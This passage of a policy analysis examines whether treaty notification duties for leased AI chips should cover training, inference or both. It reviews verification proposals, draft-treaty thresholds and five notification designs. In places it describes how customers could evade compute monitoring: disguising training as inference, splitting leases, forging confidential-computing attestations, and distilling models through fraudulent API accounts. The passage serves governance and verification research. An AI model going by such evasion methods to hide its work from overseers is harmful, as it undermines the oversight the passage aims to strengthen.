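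An agent designing a better training method produces tokens in the same way as one booking a hotel. Only the prompts, outputs and tools show the difference. An API operator can read these and uses them to look for distillation, but the cloud provider supplying the compute usually can't.

### Asking the customer

The simplest way to fill these gaps is to ask customers about their workloads. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first identify which of its clusters are large enough to train a leading model. It would then verify the identity of any customer who wants to use one and ask them to declare what they intend to run. Software would compare the declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up where the two disagreed or the classification was uncertain.

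Customers' declarations about how they will use chips are easier to check in some cases than in others. A provider can check a declaration that 2,000 chips will serve a chatbot by looking for daily peaks in use and many separate connections to users, but it can't check a promise that nobody will train on the outputs. The customer may not know at the start whether it will train on them. A company that rents chips for three months to answer questions may decide in the second month to keep the answers as training data, so a declaration that was honest at signing can later become wrong.

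Contracts can deal with part of this. A provider could require the customer to report a change of use, keep records and answer questions, and could suspend the account after a false declaration. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already enforce terms of service and could add conditions about AI development. But suspension is a weak penalty for a customer who has finished training and copied the model elsewhere. And although a contract lets the provider ask for evidence, it doesn't make that evidence easier to verify.

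*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a stronger proposed check, in which an inspector re-runs randomly chosen parts of a declared job to see whether they produce the declared results. If a customer says that certain code and data turned one saved version of a model into the next, the inspector can repeat that stretch of training and compare the result. The inspector needs the code, the data and suitable chips, and could miss a discrepancy confined to a few steps.

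*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped hash of all traffic in and out of a data centre to make sure that the operator's declaration is complete. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The operator could later have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. The paper does not settle how to decide what kind of job each declaration describes, so the jobs would still need to be classified.

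*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds a different type of check, which rules out some uses of chips. If a group of chips has only slow links to the outside, it can't take part in a large parallel training run, whatever the customer declares. This check is useful for pretraining but rules out much less in RL, because the machines that generate attempts don't need fast links to one another.

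### Encryption and privacy

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep code and data encrypted while a chip works on them, so that even the provider can't read them. Nvidia has included it since the H100. It prevents a provider from inspecting a job to check whether it is training or inference, although the provider can still measure power and traffic from outside the server. It could also help verification, because the hardware can sign a statement about which code ran, and a customer could show that statement to a regulator without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues thought that customers might eventually use this method to prove which data they had trained on, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested the techniques in commercial use.

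Such a statement is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on the equivalent features in Intel and AMD processors, and cite a low-cost attack on Nvidia's version. Nvidia says its system is not designed to protect against advanced physical attacks. That limit may be acceptable to a company that wants to hide its data from an ordinary cloud provider. It is a bigger problem for a treaty, because the potential forger could be a government with the chips in its own laboratory.

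Customers may object even to measurements that exclude their data. A competitor can infer from the size, timing and rhythm of a training run when the next model is due, and many large cloud providers develop models themselves. Finer measurements reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier work that used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of mixture-of-experts models. Someone could misuse a probe installed to tell training from inference to collect trade secrets. The once-a-second readings that Rahman and Tajdari used are much less detailed, which is a good reason to prefer them where someone can guarantee that they are genuine.

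Monitoring can also spread beyond its original purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that hardware monitoring could be used to surveil people who use chips legitimately. Heim and colleagues would check only the few customers who rent enough compute to build a leading model. That limit would be harder to keep if small jobs needed checking too.

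### Could another government rely on the result?

The customer would declare a use, the provider would check it, the provider's government would pass on the notice, and another government would have to decide whether to believe it. The provider earns money from the lease and may not want to accuse a large customer, and its government may have encouraged the deal.

Rahman and Tajdari list what the hardware must guarantee if the chips' operator might cheat. The readings must come from a source that the operator can't alter. The chip must sign them so that nobody can substitute readings from another job, and secure hardware must verify that the monitoring software is the approved version. Ansari considers workload classification usable today where everyone cooperates, but finds that the tools most needed for verifying treaties are the least mature. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip monitoring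 would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. He also argues for a lower standard than perfect protection, since it may be enough, as in nuclear inspections, that tampering leaves traces.

Until then, other governments would largely have to trust a classification. The simpler records are easier to audit because an inspector can compare the number of chips and the length of a lease with purchase records, payments and electricity bills. Falsifying all of these consistently takes more effort than changing a label from "training" to "inference".

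A company's incentive to disguise training also depends on the consequences of disclosing it. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. A company might accept that slowdown to avoid a ban, but it would have less reason to if disclosure led only to a notice between governments, unless it badly wanted to keep the project secret.

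## Which workloads should a treaty notification duty cover?

Most treaty proposals aim to restrict large training runs, so they depend on telling training from inference, even though a foreign government could check a chip count more easily than a workload label. Shavit (2023) made an early proposal of this kind, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as monitoring compute to verify rules on large-scale training. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, researchers still disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only pretraining or also later training and inference.

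### A draft treaty that permits inference

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The institute is a US group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft limits training with three thresholds. The last column shows how long the 758 H100s in the worked example would take to reach each one at 40% utilisation.

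| Threshold | FLOP | What follows | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | $10^{22}$ | Report before the run starts; US and Chinese inspectors must approve it | 9 hours |
| Strict, for post-training | $10^{23}$ | Ban on the run | 4 days |
| Strict, for any training run | $10^{24}$ | Ban on the run | 39 days |

The draft defines a "training run" as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). "Post-training" is training that follows pretraining, and also includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that states can't stop people from using open weights that are already public, but can prevent large modifications to them. Under these definitions, a customer who spent the whole 90-day lease adapting an open-weight model would exceed the second limit within the first week.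 The four-hour fine-tuning run, at $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, would stay below all three limits and need no report.

The draft lets people keep running existing models. Chatbots have legitimate uses, and Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

The draft also requires states to give 14 days' notice before they move AI chips, at home or abroad, and a technical body must approve the move. Renting out chips doesn't move them, so this rule doesn't cover it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that companies in states outside the agreement could still rent chips inside it, and mention a ban on remote access, or on API access, as possible additions. The draft can do without a rental rule because inspectors would already be monitoring every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, whoever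 rents it. A treaty that only required notices would have no such inspectors, so it couldn't safely adopt the draft's permission for inference.

AI agents that write code for a model developer would fall under a different article, which restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. States must not host such research or supply controlled chips for it. One situation in the commentary resembles a foreign lease, with a company in one country employing someone in a second who operates chips in a third.

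Scher and colleagues also say that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, or could automate a large part of AI development. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of either. A year later Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, though agents still failed when they had to run whole projects alone. The condition for controlling inference is closer to being met than when they wrote the draft, but it isn't clearly met.

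An appendix to the draft describes a possible path to the full treaty, whose second stage is a notification duty. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Once a year they would also confidentially disclose the purpose, hardware and data-centre locations of their most consequential systems. Deployment is mostly inference, so the notification duty would cover inference even though the plan's final stage leaves it unrestricted. This is consistent because notification only requires states to exchange information.

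*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers both training and inference from the start. Organisations that own or use large clusters, including cloud providers, would declare what they have and what they do with it. A verifier would then use separate methods to check declared training, declared inference and non-AI work. The paper includes deployment because some rules would apply to it, such as a duty to test a powerful model before releasing it widely. It covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a 758-chip lease would be too small. This limit is partly meant to avoid intruding on smaller users, though the paper accepts that a dangerous deployment might fall below it.

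### Five designs and five cases

The comparison that follows is original analysis. None of the proposals above makes it, and the verdicts are judgements.

Suppose that the state where the chips are located must notify the other parties, and that the duty begins just above 12 million aggregate TPP, the threshold in the US licence rule. A lease of 758 H100s just exceeds it. Keeping the threshold fixed shows what each design's treatment of workloads adds or leaves out. The designs are:

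1. **Capacity.** States notify every lease above the threshold, whatever the customer runs.
2. **Training only.** States notify a lease above the threshold if the customer trains a model on it.
3. **Declared use.** States notify every lease above the threshold, with the use the customer has declared, and send a further notice if that use changes.
4. **Listed exemptions.** States notify every lease above the threshold except those for a short list of narrow uses.
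5. **Separate instrument.** A second agreement covers access to models through APIs and leaves leases to one of the other designs.

The first case is a lease of 20,000 H100s for pretraining. In 90 days it could supply about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, six times the European threshold for systemic risk. The next three cases each use 758 H100s, the second to adapt an open-weight model, the third to serve a chatbot, and the fourth to run agents that write code for a model developer. In the fifth case, a customer rents no chips and collects outputs through an API account.

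| Design | Pretraining, 20,000 chips | Adapting an open model, 758 chips | Chatbot, 758 chips | Coding agents for a developer, 758 chips | API account, no chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Caught | Caught, use unknown | Caught, use unknown | Caught, use unknown | Missed |
| Training only | Caught | Caught only if the weights change on the rented chips | Left out on purpose | Missed | Missed |
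| Declared use | Caught | Caught and labelled | Caught and labelled | Caught, but the label is hard to check | Missed |
| Listed exemptions | Caught | Caught | Depends on the list | Caught, unless it passes for an exempt use | Missed |
| Separate instrument | Left to a lease rule | Left to a lease rule | Left to a lease rule | Left to a lease rule | Caught if the operator can link the accounts |

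Any design for leases catches the 20,000-chip pretraining run. The choice between them depends on the smaller leases.

When a customer adapts an open model, a training-only duty works if the customer changes the weights on the rented chips. If those chips only generate attempts for an RL run that updates the model elsewhere, the host state has no training to report. The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft appears to cover the whole run, but only the customer, who is in another state, knows about all of it. The host could more simply ask how often the customer will replace the weights on the rented chips.

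**Coding agents.** A provider that can't read the prompts can't tell an AI developer's coding agents from a bank's, but it can usually find out whether the customer or its parent company develops AI models. A notice could therefore record the customer's business as well as the workload. The customer's business is only a rough guide to what the agents are doing, because a developer may use them for its accounts, and it can also rent compute through a contractor. Recording it would still give the receiving government a reason to examine a lease otherwise described only as "inference".

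Under the capacity design, the chatbot lease produces the same notice as the two leases beside it in the table, even though the chatbot customer gets no new model. The three leases are the same on the day of signing. Each gives the customer 758 chips for 90 days, and the customer can change what the chips do within hours.

A list of exempt uses could cover the chatbot, depending on its wording. The US exemption for recommender systems wouldn't cover it. An exemption for "serving a finished model" would, but it would also cover the coding agents and perhaps the chips that generate attempts for RL, which are the cases that matter most. Narrower exemptions, for weather forecasting or video rendering, would do little harm but remove few notices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests two ways to handle non-AI work in AI data centres that could make such exemptions unnecessary or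 easier to check. The customer could move the work to other kinds of chip, or the verifier could classify it from its code or data movements. Either way, a cluster that stops doing exempt work would need a notice, so the parties would also have to write a rule on changes of use.

No lease rule covers an API account. If an API operator in Singapore rents 2,000 chips in Japan, Japan would report the operator's lease, but the notice would not mention an account in a third country that receives the model's answers.

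A separate instrument would need its own trigger. Volume alone would not be enough, because on the earlier assumptions, the exchanges in Anthropic's February account held slightly fewer tokens than a company with 1,000 employees would use in a year. The instrument would have to rely on the API operator's evidence of concealment, which often becomes clear only after the collection is over, so it would work more like an incident report than a notice of a transfer. That is a good reason to keep it out of the lease rule, where it would bring disputes about evidence into a procedure that otherwise needs little more than a contract.

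### When the use changes

A declared-use duty works only if the parties define a change of use. If any training counted, a chatbot company that spent four hours fine-tuning its model would trigger a notice between governments. If only a permanent switch counted, a customer could alternate between serving and training without triggering one.

One option is to set a share of the lease. Suppose a further notice is due when a use that the customer hasn't declared takes up more than 10% of the chip-hours in any 30 days. (The figure is only an illustration.) On 758 chips, 10% is 72 hours with every chip in use. The four-hour fine-tuning run falls well below it. The largest training job that escapes notice takes about

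$$758 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \times 259{,}200 \approx 7.8 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which happens to lie just below the post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

On a lease of 20,000 chips, the same 10% would hide a training job of about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, twice the draft's limit for any training run. The parties would therefore need a fixed limit as well. If that limit were 55,000 H100-hours, roughly what the 10% rule allows on the smaller lease, a customer with 20,000 chips would pass it in under three hours of training, but those hours would supply as much compute as the smaller customer's three days.

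Customers don't always know in advance what they will do, so requiring notice before every change would turn many honest customers into violators. Regular confirmation would be more realistic. Scher and colleagues would have states update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days, and customers could confirm or correct their declared use on the same schedule. Large switches to training could still require prompt notice, because the provider has some chance of detecting them.

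Some customers would declare "mixed use" from the start to avoid reporting changes later. If most did so, the label would be useless. The form could instead ask for rough shares, such as whether training will use less than a tenth, a tenth to half, or more than half of the chip-hours.

### How many notices?

Nobody has published a count of leases above 758 H100s, but the estimates of rented compute give a ceiling for Chinese customers. King's lower bound was 670,000 H100-equivalents. If every lease were just large enough to need a notice, that capacity would make up

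$$\frac{670{,}000}{758} \approx 880$$

leases at any one time. The real number would be lower because many of the reported leases are much larger. If all 880 ran for 90 days and others then replaced them, states would send about 3,600 notices a year. King's upper bound of 9 million H100-equivalents would allow nearly 12,000 leases at a time, which would need more staff but is still a manageable number of short forms.

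The threshold probably affects the number of notices more than the choice of workloads does. If it fell to the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues use for monitoring, the lower ceiling would rise from 880 to about 42,000, a factor of 47. Leaving out inference would offset that increase only if at least 98% of leases were for inference. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A low threshold may suit a ban on dangerous training, but under a notification duty it would produce so many notices that the important leases would be hard to find.

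API access is on another scale. Anthropic's February report alone counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many times more than the lower ceiling on leases.

A high threshold encourages customers to split their leases. A company that wants 2,000 chips could take three leases of 667 from different providers. Ansari's hardware paper identifies this as the main difficulty with customer checks and describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers track each customer's accumulated chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of a threshold. Tracking chip-hours would also catch a customer who rents 757 chips for three years. Governments would still have to add up each parent company's leases across providers, and share the totals if the leases are in different countries. A duty that covered only training would also require every provider to classify workloads reliably.

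A duty that includes inference should also measure a cluster's size by both speed and total memory, or it will miss much of the hardware best suited to inference. Scher and colleagues count a cluster as large if it exceeds 16 H100s on either measure. They added the memory limit to prevent hidden distributed training, but it would also help with chips built for inference. If an H20 is six times less powerful than an H200, as estimated, about 4,500 H20s would stay below a speed threshold set at 758 H100s. Only 632 H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, would match the memory of 758 H100s.

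### Secrecy, false labels and the receiving state

Even if it doesn't name the workload, a notice of a 20,000-chip lease suggests that a large model is being developed, and adding "pretraining" removes most of the doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats declarations of who owns which clusters as less sensitive than declarations of use. But its declarations of use would include model weights, data and code, which a notice doesn't need. States could give chip numbers in broad bands and keep the notices confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks, offers a precedent for this confidentiality.

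Disclosing locations carries a different risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a government could use a list of large data centres to choose military targets. The paper adds that a similar danger didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. A notice about a lease could leave out the address, because the receiving state mainly needs to know the country, the customer and the amount of compute. Without the address, though, the receiving state couldn't compare the notice with satellite images.

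A training-only duty gives companies the strongest reason to mislabel their work. A customer that calls its training run inference avoids the notice altogether, and the provider gains nothing by checking. Classifiers offer limited help, because many of their alarms would be false at a provider with few training customers. Under a declared-use duty, a false label changes one line of a notice that the state sends anyway, so the customer hides less by lying. The false label is also a written statement that someone can later disprove.

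Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting staff check the declarations relevant to their own work and report discrepancies in private. This could work for a company's main training run, but it would be less useful for a 758-chip lease, which a small and loyal team could run.

When a label proves false, the parties also have to decide whether the provider or the customer is to blame. The same paper proposes using reporting as evidence. A provider or host government that reports a violation is probably not part of it, while one that stays silent may be. This gives providers a reason to report changes of use, but it is harsh on a provider that didn't notice the change, so a notification duty should cover only what the provider can reasonably see.

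A state that receives notices can add up a rival's rented capacity and see whether the total is growing, without having to trust any label. It can also ask the host about a particular lease. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists requests for clarification as the mildest response to an ambiguous finding, followed by investigations, more intrusive checks, pauses and partial penalties. A treaty that creates only a notification duty would support requests for clarification and leave the other responses to other agreements.

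The host would not welcome some uses of a notice. A notice from Malaysia about a Chinese customer could help US officials enforce their licence rule, and Malaysia might lose the business. A promise not to use notices for export enforcement would not fully remove this risk, because officials would still have the information. Notice of a large pretraining run could also lead a rival to speed up its own. These risks are greatest for the leases that everyone agrees a treaty should cover, so leaving out inference does little to reduce them.

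### Leaving inference out or including it

The best reason to leave inference out is that running a model is now ordinary business. Most customers who rent chips to serve a chatbot give a foreign government no cause for concern. Ansari points out that checks on training customers cover a few large, identifiable companies, whereas checks on inference must handle vast numbers of small and often automated requests. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. He assesses 20 inference-stage mechanisms and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A duty to report inference might therefore bind only honest states.

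These are good objections to a treaty that monitors what people ask a model, but they are much weaker against one that requires notice of a lease, because that notice requires a contract and a count of chips. The chatbot in the third case may handle 46 million exchanges a day, but the host would send one notice about it. Dishonest states could evade any notification duty by not declaring a lease. A duty that covers only training makes evasion easier, because they could also falsely label training as another workload.

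The best argument for including inference is that customers can use rented inference capacity for purposes they didn't declare. They can generate attempts for RL, write training data, run agents for a model developer, or free up chips at home for other work. A host state can rarely tell these uses from running a chatbot, and it may find out only after the lease has ended. If the duty covers all large leases, no one has to decide at the outset which of them will matter.

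One objection is that a duty covering every workload may give officials little useful information. Officials who receive hundreds of notices about chatbots may stop reading them, or may treat a harmless service as a threat because it runs on many chips. The objection is strong if the threshold is 16 chips. It is weaker at 758, since there would be few enough notices to sort by size, declared use and whether the customer develops models.

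On this analysis, the best of the five designs is a declared-use duty for all large leases, with few or no exemptions and a separate instrument for model access. The chip count should be the binding part of the notice, and the declared use should be a guide to interpreting it. The notice should also record whether the customer can take trained weights away. If the parties insisted on a threshold near 16 chips, there would be too many notices to read, and it would be better to exempt ordinary inference even though some cases would be missed.
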